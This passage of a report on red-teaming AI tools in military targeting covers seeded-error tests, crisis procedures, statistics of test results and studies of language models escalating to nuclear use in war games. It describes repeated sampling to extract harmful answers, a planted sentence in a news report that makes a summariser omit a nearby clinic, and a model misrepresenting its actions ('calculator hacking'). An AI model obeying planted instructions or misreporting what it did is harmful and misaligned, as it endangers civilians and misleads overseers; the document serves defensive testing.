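Trained screeners also miss threats more often when threats are rare. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new US screening officers. The officers found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. They also caught more of the rare threats after a session with frequent threats and immediate feedback, partly because they had become more willing to raise an alarm.

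A red team that wants to measure performance should keep seeded errors about as rare as real ones. If half the items in a test are false, the catch rate will probably look too good. Frequent errors with immediate feedback are better suited to training, for instance at the start of a shift. It is uncertain whether the frequency of errors affects the catch rate as strongly in targeting, because searching an image for a few seconds differs from reading sources for half an hour.

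The airport method depends on missed test items being harmless, which they are not in targeting. A passenger whose artificial gun goes unnoticed boards with a harmless bag, but when a reviewer misses an artificial target, a real aircraft or missile follows.

### Live work, shadow runs and exercises

The table compares the three settings in which a headquarters can seed errors.

| Setting | What it measures well | Main weakness | Suitable use |
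|---|---|---|---|
| Live work | Normal behaviour under real pressure | A missed error could reach an approval; the test takes time from real decisions | Low-risk products, such as a supply forecast |
| Shadow run | Review of realistic items at a normal pace | Staff know that their decisions have no effect | Target nominations and other lethal decisions |
| Exercise | Teamwork across all steps, including the commander's | Few repetitions; staff expect surprises | Errors that several sections have to catch together |

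A technical safeguard that looks reliable may still be too weak for live targeting. Suppose software withdraws seeded errors from the live queue before approval and works 999 times in 1,000. A headquarters that seeds 60 errors a month, or 720 a year, would have about a 51 percent chance of at least one failure in a year. Human reviewers might still stop the error, but the headquarters can't assume they will, because that is what the test is meant to find out.

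Live seeding also affects decisions about real targets. A reviewer who sees a surprising nomination may assume it is a test and either reject it without further scrutiny or approve it, expecting someone to withdraw it. A shadow run avoids this problem because reviewers know that none of their decisions can kill anyone.

The rules that the headquarters uses for attacks on the isolated copy apply here as well, including the tags that the live system rejects. Seeding adds five safeguards:

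1. The approval button in the shadow run only writes to a log, and nobody on shift there can authorise a strike.
2. Every screen carries a "shadow run" banner. Staff may know that the whole queue is harmless, as long as they do not know which items are false.
3. Two people outside the reviewing staff hold the list of seeded errors, so that one absence cannot leave the headquarters unable to identify them.
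4. Reviewers cannot copy, print or send items from the queue, and they do not take notes out of the room.
5. At the end of each shift, the two list-holders account for every error. If one is missing, they stop the run and warn the live targeting staff.

The shadow run is safe but less realistic than live work, because reviewers may relax or try unusually hard. The red team can check for both by comparing activity logs from the shadow run and live work. If reviewers open three sources per nomination in live work but six in the shadow run, the measured catch rate is probably higher than the rate in live work.

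### Sixty seeded errors in 30 days

The hypothetical headquarters normally places one seeded error a day in a shadow queue. These spot checks take little effort, but a reviewer who receives a single stored nomination will suspect something, and 30 errors a month are too few to compare types of error or shifts. The headquarters therefore runs a larger test before a new team of ten reviewers takes over. The incoming reviewers spend 30 days in a shadow run with 6,000 replayed nominations and 60 seeded errors, or about one error in every 100 items. Together they review 202 items a day, with just under 30 minutes for each. This is almost the same pace as live work, though a crisis would leave them less time. All the figures are invented.

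The reviewers catch 45 of the 60 seeded errors, or 75 percent, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Before looking at the misses, the red team checks how often the reviewers rejected the replayed nominations, because people who rejected three-quarters of everything at random would also catch about 45 seeded errors. The reviewers rejected only 240 of the 6,000 replayed nominations, or 4 percent, so they were clearly telling the difference. The team has an analyst examine those 240, because the reviewers may have found real errors that their predecessors missed.

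The next step is to separate the results by type of error and by shift.

| Seeded error | Caught by day | Caught at night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on an object visible in the image | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 20 |
| Stale entry in the target database | 9 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 15 of 20 |
| Summary that omits a nearby clinic | 3 of 6 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 20 |
| **Total** | **24 of 30** | **21 of 30** | **45 of 60** |

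The day and night shifts did equally well within each type of error. The night shift's overall catch rate was lower, at 70 percent against 80 percent by day, only because it received 14 of the 20 omitted clinics, the hardest errors to catch. A commander who saw only the totals might change the rota needlessly. In the next run, the team should divide each type of error evenly between the shifts.

The type of error matters much more. The reviewers caught every wrong label but only half of the omitted clinics, so the overall catch rate of 75 percent depends on the mix of errors that the team seeded. The headquarters should not apply that rate to real use unless its system makes the two types of error in similar proportions.

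The activity log shows that in nine of the ten missed clinic cases, the reviewer read the summary but never opened the report behind it. Showing the original passage beside the summary might help. In four of the five missed stale entries, the reviewer opened the image, which displayed its date, and approved the target anyway. Because displaying the date was not enough, the system could require reviewers to type it in before they continue.

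Time per item is harder to interpret. The reviewers spent a median of 12 minutes on the errors they missed and 31 on those they caught. Haste may have caused the misses, but a reviewer who notices nothing wrong will also finish sooner, and one who finds a discrepancy will spend longer investigating it. To separate these explanations, the team can run another 40 omitted clinics and randomly assign reviewers to spend at least 25 minutes on each item or to work at their own pace. If both groups still catch about 50 percent, more time alone will not help, and the headquarters should change what the reviewers see.

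## Red teaming during a crisis

When a border clash turns into open fighting, the hypothetical headquarters can no longer spend 25 minutes on every item. Its system now nominates 1,000 targets a day instead of 200. The ten reviewers still have 100 hours between them, so the time for each nomination falls from 30 minutes to six, or to three minutes per review if the commander wants two separate reviews.

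More nominations also bring more errors. If one nomination in 200 is bad, the reviewers receive five bad ones a day instead of one. If haste also cuts the share they catch from 75 to 50 percent, they miss ten every four days instead of one. These figures, like all those for this headquarters, are invented.

The commander can give reviewers more time for each nomination by limiting review to the number of targets the force can strike. If the hypothetical force can strike 300 a day, slightly fewer than US forces averaged in the Iran campaign, reviewers who look only at the 300 highest-ranked nominations have 20 minutes for each. This makes the ranking more important, so the red team should also look at a few nominations just below the cut-off.

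### What has to be ready beforehand

Before a crisis, a headquarters needs a small fixed test set, a few scenarios, a person who can suspend the software, and a way of working without it.

The test set at the invented headquarters contains 40 stored nominations with known answers: ten stale entries, ten summaries that omit a civilian site, ten decoys and ten sound targets. The team runs it after every release test to provide a baseline. A fault that spoils one nomination in ten has about a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 40 cases. For a fault that spoils one in 200, the chance is only 18 percent. A good result therefore means nothing has gone badly wrong since the last run, but rare faults may remain.

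The scenarios are short scripts with a starting event, a deadline and a list of roles. Staff can fill in the current names and places in a few minutes.

The power to suspend the software should belong to a named person on every shift. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable individual for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Suspension needs a separate appointment, because one fault can affect hundreds of engagements at once. At the invented headquarters, the chief of operations holds this power by day and a deputy holds it at night. Either can switch off any part of the system without asking, but only the commander can switch it back on. The commander has also approved three triggers in advance:

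- a site on the no-strike list appears among the nominations;
- the system stops flagging three or more of the ten stale entries in the test set that it used to flag;
- a data feed stops updating and the screen gives no warning.

Working by hand, the ten reviewers can prepare 40 nominations a day at two and a half hours each. Switching everything off would therefore cut nominations from 1,000 a day to 40, and few officers would dare to do it. They need smaller steps. They could turn off the summaries and read the original reports, or stop nominating fixed sites and continue nominating mobile targets seen in images from the same day.

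Staff also need to practice working manually. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that staff who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments on their own. The invented headquarters spends two hours of each exercise working from a target list exported that morning. This list has the same outdated entries as the live one, so the staff still have to check image dates.

### What fits into 24 hours, six hours and 30 minutes

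In a crisis, all four members of the red team come on duty, which gives the team 40 working hours a day. The table shows how they use the time available before a decision, with hours of work in brackets.

| Time available | Red-team work | Team hours | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Run the test set with ten new local cases (4); find the newest image of 30 highly ranked fixed sites (15); hold a shadow run at six minutes per item (8); test the plan's assumptions (5); brief the commander and keep a reserve (8) | 40 | 4 |
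| 6 hours | Run the test set (2); check images of 20 sites (10); trace ten approved nominations (5); test the plan's assumptions (4); brief the commander (3) | 24 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | Run the test set (0.5); check images of the two sites where an error could kill the most civilians (1); question three assumptions with the shift chief (0.5) | 2 | 0 |

In the shadow run, four reviewers spend an hour on 40 items, eight of them seeded errors. They could have reviewed 40 real nominations in that time. Eight errors are too few to measure a catch rate, but enough to detect a collapse. If the true rate were still 75 percent, the reviewers would catch two or fewer of the eight in less than one run in 200. Reviewers tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are this frequent, so a low score is especially worrying.

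The team should first stop developing new attacks on the system. This work takes 240 hours, and its results help the vendor fix the next version but don't help staff decide on tonight's strikes. The team should then drop large random samples of the database and long-term statistics. The commander should also freeze the model version, except for updates that repair a dangerous fault, because each new version needs a 90-hour release test. Evidence that the enemy is already tampering with the system would justify moving hours back to developing attacks.

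The last checks a red team should drop in a crisis are when images of fixed sites near civilians were taken and whether warnings reach the person approving a strike. These checks take minutes and concern errors that nobody can reverse. Mobile targets will seem more urgent than fixed sites, as they apparently did before the Minab strike.

### Three quick ways to test assumptions

The team also has to challenge the plan that the software supports, and three techniques fit into an hour or less.

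In a **key assumptions check**, the staff write down what must be true for the plan to work. For each assumption, they ask what evidence supports it, how old that evidence is, and what they would see if the assumption were false. One assumption might be that the satellite feed has covered the whole area since the fighting began. If nobody can say when the last image of the northern sector arrived, someone has to find out before the next strike there.

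There seems to be no published controlled experiment on the assumptions check. The nearest evidence concerns a related method in which analysts score each piece of evidence against several competing explanations. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use that method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced analysts' tendency to favour their first idea, and signs that it could increase inconsistency and error. The main argument for the assumptions check is therefore that it requires few resources.

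In a **premortem**, the leader announces that the plan has failed. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and the group then collects the reasons. Klein (2007), who popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem*, wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify its causes correctly by 30 percent. That overstates the experiment he cites, *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), which examined the number and kind of explanations people gave but not whether they were right. Whether the outcome was certain seems to have mattered more than whether it was set in the past or the future, so the leader should say that the plan failed rather than that it might fail.

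In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence helps only if the staff were overconfident. In a crisis, the leader should end the exercise by choosing one or two causes of failure and assigning someone to check each.

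An assigned **devil's advocate** argues against the preferred plan regardless of personal opinion. Oren recommends the technique for war-gaming. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) found that, in a laboratory comparison, groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and accepted the decisions less readily.

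Real disagreement appears to work better than a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed at the start were less inclined to seek information supporting their preferred option, and this disagreement reduced that tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate.

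None of these experiments tested a military staff under fire, but they suggest a quick procedure. Before the discussion, each planner privately writes down their preferred course of action and the main reason for it. If someone disagrees with the majority, that person presents the opposing case. If nobody disagrees, the leader appoints a devil's advocate.

### Language models in simulated crises

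The software may also tend towards escalation. Researchers have tested for this by giving language models roles in invented crises, and several have published scenarios or code that a red team can reuse.

The early experiments are now dated because their models are several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run a country for 14 simulated days. They repeated this ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations. Every model escalated at first, and none showed a significant move towards peace over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21 percent of actions for each of the four models with safety training, but about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without it. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

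*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three models responded to a simulated crisis near Taiwan. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. A red team can run a similar test by adding a restraining instruction to its own tool and checking that the advice becomes more restrained.

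Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that such instructions can work and that calls to restrict the models were premature. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, while making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always did too little would have scored well.

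*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that, for most of the models studied, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random variation did. Two officers who ask the same question in different words could therefore receive different plans, even if the model's randomness is reduced.

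### Deadlines and nuclear threats

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to the time pressure of a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games, apparently one of six games, and in all of its games with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

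Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. The headline figures also need careful interpretation. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, which is higher than the rate for any single model (64 to 86 percent) because a game counts if either side used a weapon. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, but *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that two of these cases resulted from a rule that randomly replaced a player's action with a more violent one. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen severe nuclear options short of all-out war.

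Other designs give calmer results. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. League and Dawson expected escalation after reading Rivera and Payne. The two sides did carry out nuclear demonstrations, but at first they avoided war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data. Its 151 scenarios, written by experts in international relations, cover escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time.

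Those answers often changed between runs. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

Small changes in instructions can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In another scenario, where its side was already winning, the model launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt, and in 93 percent when the prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English. A headquarters that adds even a harmless-looking line to its tool's instructions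 should therefore rerun its crisis scenarios.

### From a simulation to the headquarters' own tool

A red team should not apply any of these rates to a fielded system. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs, but chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. The studies differed mainly in their exercises. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and made launching a sure way to win, while Jensen and colleagues offered five options and no reward for choosing any of them.

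The models in Rivera's and Payne's games also made the decisions themselves, whereas a staff officer can reject a tool's recommendation. A fielded tool has its own instructions, documents and connected software, and Jensen and colleagues write that any such configuration needs its own evaluation. A headquarters can still use simulations to learn which failures to look for, such as a tendency to favour force when the prompt contains a deadline.

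The hypothetical headquarters tests for this by adapting ten of the public scenarios to its region. It runs each one through its own tool five times with the sentence "the commander will decide in ten minutes" and five times without it. The tool ranks a strike on enemy bases first in 20 of the 50 answers with the deadline and 8 of the 50 without it. Before attributing the increase to the deadline, the team counts the scenarios in which the advice changed, because five answers to the same scenario are not independent. If the whole increase comes from one or two scenarios, their wording may be the cause.

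The increase appears in seven of the ten. The commander orders staff to leave deadlines out of their prompts and to always ask for one option that avoids force. The team then repeats the test, because instructions that restrained a small model in a game may not restrain this tool.

Past exercises are another good source of scenarios. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses crisis simulations originally designed to train people. A headquarters that reuses its own exercises can compare the tool's decisions with those of its officers, which it already has on file. It can also replay a real crisis and give the model only what was known at each point, as *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) did with the early stages of this year's Middle East conflict. In that study, models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones with many actors.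 If a headquarters finds the same pattern, it could keep using the tool to forecast fuel and ammunition needs but be more skeptical when it predicts how an enemy government will react.

### Whether a crisis is the wrong time to challenge the tools

A commander may object that the middle of a crisis is no time to question the software, because the enemy keeps moving. Each hour taken from a reviewer leaves ten nominations unreviewed. A false alarm could make staff distrust a sound system, and six hours without that system would mean 240 fewer nominations, even with the manual fallback running.

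These are good reasons not to start unfamiliar tests during the fighting, but much weaker reasons to avoid prepared ones, since the six-hour and 30-minute programmes take no reviewer time. Pressure also makes unaided judgment worse. Gerber, writing from experience rather than experiment, observes that planners with tight deadlines tend to choose whatever seems most plausible, easiest to digest and least contentious. A ranked list from a computer fits that description well.

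Review procedures can change during a crisis. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can do harm if they direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. One example would be an order to "approve the top 300 unless something looks wrong," which a tired staff might welcome. The red team should ask to see every emergency change to the review process.

The objection is strongest when the force is under attack. If a missile will arrive in four minutes, no test should delay the decision to shoot it down, and the red team can examine the recommendation afterwards. Most planned strikes on fixed sites can wait for a test, because a building will usually still be there in half an hour. The commander can write crisis orders that let defensive decisions go ahead without waiting for the red team, but hold a strike on a fixed site near civilians until someone has checked the date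 of the newest image.

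## Working out what the test results prove

The hypothetical red team's monthly report contains three results, again with invented figures: the new model passed 300 trials without a failure, reviewers caught 45 of 60 seeded errors, and two teams of attackers found 29 weaknesses. A commander could easily read more into each figure than the tests support, but simple arithmetic and a few questions are enough to check them.

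### No failures in 300 trials

In the trials, the team ran 300 randomly drawn stored nominations through the new model and found no summaries that left out a civilian site. A model that failed on one nomination in 100 would have a 4.9 percent chance of passing all 300 (0.99 to the power of 300), and a worse model would have a smaller chance. The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. Over the 6,000 nominations in the life of a model version, that could mean up to about 60 failures.

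The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* offers a formula for other levels of confidence. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the limit to about 92 failures.

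The true number of failures could be zero, so the limit is not a forecast. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. If one model had passed 30 trials and an equally good one had passed 3,000, their limits would be 10 percent and 0.1 percent.

The limit can also be far too low. If the 300 nominations were really ten images each of 30 sites, the team has closer to 30 independent trials, and the limit is 10 percent, or 600 failures. If only 50 of the images showed snow, the limit for snow is 6 percent, and if none did, the test gives no limit for snow. If the people checking the summaries would notice only half of the omissions, the overall limit doubles to 2 percent.

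More testing lowers the limit slowly. To show that a version will fail at most once in 6,000 nominations, the team would need 18,000 trials without a failure. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take all ten reviewers three months, and the vendor would have replaced the model three times by then.

### How many errors get past the reviewers

The reviewers caught 75 percent of the seeded errors, but there were only 60, so luck could have moved the rate noticeably. A quick estimate of the margin of error is twice the square root of (0.75 × 0.25 / 60), or about 11 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works better for small samples, gives a 95 percent range of 63 to 84 percent.

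A commander will usually care more about the errors that reviewers miss. If 2 percent of the 6,000 nominations are wrong, the reviewers miss about 30 of the 120 errors, with an interval of 19 to 45.

That range depends on the 2 percent figure, which is only the team's guess. If the share of wrong nominations is somewhere between 1 and 4 percent, the number missed could be anywhere from 9 to 89. Checking a random sample of nominations for errors may therefore narrow the range more than seeding another 60 errors would.

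Results for each type of error are less certain than the total. The reviewers caught 10 of the 20 summaries that omitted a clinic, which is consistent with a true catch rate of 30 to 70 percent. They caught all 20 wrong labels, but this does not rule out a miss rate of one in eight. The interval is also too narrow if the results depend on one another, for instance if two tired reviewers made most of the mistakes.

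No interval allows for the difference between seeded and real errors. The red team wrote the seeded errors and threw out any that an independent checker could not find. Real errors include some that nobody on the team imagined and some that no reviewer could detect from the screen, so the catch rate for real errors is probably lower. If it were 50 percent, 60 errors would get through, well above the range of 19 to 45. The team can test for this by seeding past near misses and comparing their catch rate with that of the invented errors.

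### Estimating what both teams missed

The headquarters also had two teams, its own and a visiting one, attack identical copies of the system without sharing notes. One found 20 weaknesses and the other found 15. Both found six of the same weaknesses, so together they found 29 different ones.

The overlap gives an estimate of how many weaknesses remain. The visitors found six of the home team's 20 weaknesses, or 30 percent. If they also found 30 percent of all the weaknesses in the system, their 15 findings imply a total of 50 (20 × 15 ÷ 6). The two teams found 29 between them, so 21 are still undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. According to *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), software developers can use it too, if they leave the flaws that one team found unfixed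 and check whether another team finds them.

The estimate is rough because so few findings overlap. An overlap of five would have given a total of 60, and an overlap of seven about 43. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 50 to 47, and the usual margin of error runs from the 29 already found to about 67.

Teams that think alike make the estimate too low. Suppose the system has 50 weaknesses, but both teams took the same course and use the same attack software. They again find 20 and 15, but now 12 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 25. Since the teams have found 23 different weaknesses, the commander would conclude that two remain, when 27 do.

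The same thing happens without shared training if some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors looking for 30 defects in software. In one set of 1,000 simulated inspections, each inspector had a 45 percent chance of finding each of ten easy defects and a 5 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. The typical pair found about nine defects, and the median estimate of the total was 12. When every defect was easy to find and both inspectors were skilled, the median estimate was almost exactly right.

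Results from real inspections are mixed. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that capture-recapture estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. In *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student project, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that in the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, people rediscovered severe vulnerabilities more often than other vulnerabilities. A large overlap between two teams' findings may therefore mean only that both found the conspicuous faults.

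The estimate will be too high if the teams divide up the work. If one attacks the sensors and the other the documents, their findings will hardly overlap, however few weaknesses exist. The formula is meaningful only if both teams could have found the same weaknesses.

El-Emam and Laitenberger still judged Chapman's version useful for deciding whether to inspect again, because a wrong estimate of the total can lead to the right decision. A small overlap between the findings of teams with the same task gives the commander a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is a much weaker reason to stop.

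There may be no fixed total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, sees no reason to believe the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice, and recommends investing in fast repairs and resilient systems. The argument is at least as strong for language models, since an attacker can reword a planted instruction indefinitely. The 50 is therefore best understood as the number of weaknesses teams like these could find with similar time and tools.

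### Enemies who search

The limit of 1 percent and the 30 missed errors describe ordinary use, where cases arrive more or less at random, but an enemy chooses the cases. Suppose the vision model fails to recognise a launcher under one netting pattern in 500. A test of 300 random patterns has a 55 percent chance of missing that pattern. An enemy who discovers the pattern will put it on every launcher, and the failure rate for launchers will rise from 0.2 percent to nearly 100 percent.

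An attacker can get a harmful answer by repeating a request that the model refused at first. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small language models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Wording changes made without hostile intent could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An enemy would probably have to rehearse on a public model to make 10,000 attempts at a request.

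When an attack is deliberate, the commander needs to know how much effort it took to succeed. A useful report might state that the team needed 60 hours, 400 attempts and no passwords to hide a launcher. If the team failed after 240 hours, the commander has learned only that this team could not carry out the attack in that time. An enemy may have more people and months to work, so it might still succeed.

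### Why the number of findings does not measure risk

If the red team doubles its hours and its findings rise from 29 to 40, the commander knows more about the system, but the system is no more dangerous. A low number is equally ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low. It adds that results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attacks they make and which tools the model can use. The definition of a finding also affects counts, including published ones, because one team may report ten misleading sentences as ten findings and another as one.

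*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests better measures, including how severe the weaknesses are, what share experts find to be false alarms, how often a weakness appears again on a second try, and how many types of threat the team covered. Coverage matters because if none of the 29 findings concerns sensors, the sensors may be sound, or the team may not have tested them.

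The severity and repeatability of a failure still don't show how likely it is. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) points out that automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but cannot show how likely those failures are in ordinary use because it concentrates on inputs that cause them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

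A small test can help estimate the risk of rare failures even if none occurs during the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that got a safe answer in testing may still have a 1 percent chance of getting a dangerous one. They measure this chance for every question in a test, then extrapolate from the ten highest to estimate the highest chance in a much larger set of questions.

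Suppose the invented headquarters does this with 1,000 stored nominations. The summary omits a nearby clinic in 0.1 percent of runs for the tenth-worst nomination, which marks the top 1 percent, and in 1 percent of runs for the worst. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 6.9 and 4.6, so the figure shrinks by a third when the number of nominations grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be about 3.1 for the worst nomination in 10,000 and 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to failure rates of about 5 and 13 percent. The actual method fits a line through ten points instead of two.

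Jones and colleagues tested the method with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 questions based on 900 were that close 86 percent of the time. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a commander, since a forecast of 5 percent could mean anything from 0.5 to 50 percent, but such a forecast is still more informative than "no failures observed".

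To measure a chance of 0.1 percent, the method needs either thousands of runs per nomination or access to the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, which a vendor may not provide. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the questions in use would resemble those in the test and that attackers would not adapt. The forecast for the clinic summaries would therefore be of little use after a move to a new theatre or against an enemy who rewrites reports until one works.

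Other methods reduce the number of runs. Angell and colleagues make a copy of the model less safe, so that harmful answers become common, and correct mathematically for the change. Their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the inside of the model, so in most headquarters only the vendor could use it. Eshra and colleagues need only the model's answers and as few as 200 tests, but they have used their method only to study answers that are far too long or repetitive. Their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, and they caution against treating these figures as rates in actual use.

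The closest equivalent to a shadow run comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model and had the new one write the next reply. They then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with what happened after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something.

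Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment differed from the live one. Williams and colleagues estimate that without that difference, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A headquarters should therefore give its shadow run the same tools, data feeds and instructions as the live system. Even a perfect copy will seldom reveal very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

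### How much of a result survives a new model

The OpenAI data also show how quickly test results can go out of date. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by more than a factor of 1.5. Overall, the simulation predicted the new rates no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better mainly where rates had changed substantially, and nobody knows in advance which rates those will be. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, extremist content became about 18 times as common, though the ratio is uncertain because the starting rate was so low. Calculator hacking appeared for the first time in GPT-5.1, so a retest limited to known failures would have missed it.

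These updates are all within one family of chat models from one company. Switching suppliers, as in Maven's move away from Claude, could plausibly change more. How much of the invented headquarters' test evidence still holds after a model change depends on what each test measured.

| Result | After a new model arrives |
|---|---|
| Share of 100 database entries that were out of date | Still valid until the sites or records change |
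| No failures in 300 trials | No longer a valid limit; the team needs a new run |
| 75 percent catch rate | Valid only if the new model's errors look like the old ones and staff trust it to the same degree |
| 29 known weaknesses | A list of attacks to repeat; some may no longer work |
| Estimated total of 50 weaknesses | No longer valid, because the new version may have added some and removed others |

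The team can reuse the 300 nominations to see what has changed if the vendor has not trained or adjusted the model on them. If the vendor has done so, a second clean result may show only that the model can handle those 300 cases, and the team needs a new random sample before it can claim a limit of 1 percent again.

Results can also go out of date between updates. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more over one model's life than between models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. The headquarters should record the date, model version, region and instructions in force with every limit and catch rate.

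## Getting findings decided on, fixed and retested

On day 12 of its 30-day calendar, the red team at the invented headquarters hides a sentence in a copied news report, telling the language model to leave out medical facilities. The system then summarises the intelligence on a warehouse without mentioning the clinic next door. The team makes 40 attempts with different reports, and 12 succeed. All figures for this headquarters are invented. Finding the flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone changes the software, the data or the way staff use them.

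### One finding, from report to closure

The red-team leader writes a one-page report the same day. It gives the model version, the 12 successes in 40 attempts, the steps to reproduce the attack and the access an enemy would need, which is only a website that the headquarters already monitors. It also names the people who could fix the weakness. If the report said only that summaries were unreliable, the operations staff would have to guess what to do.

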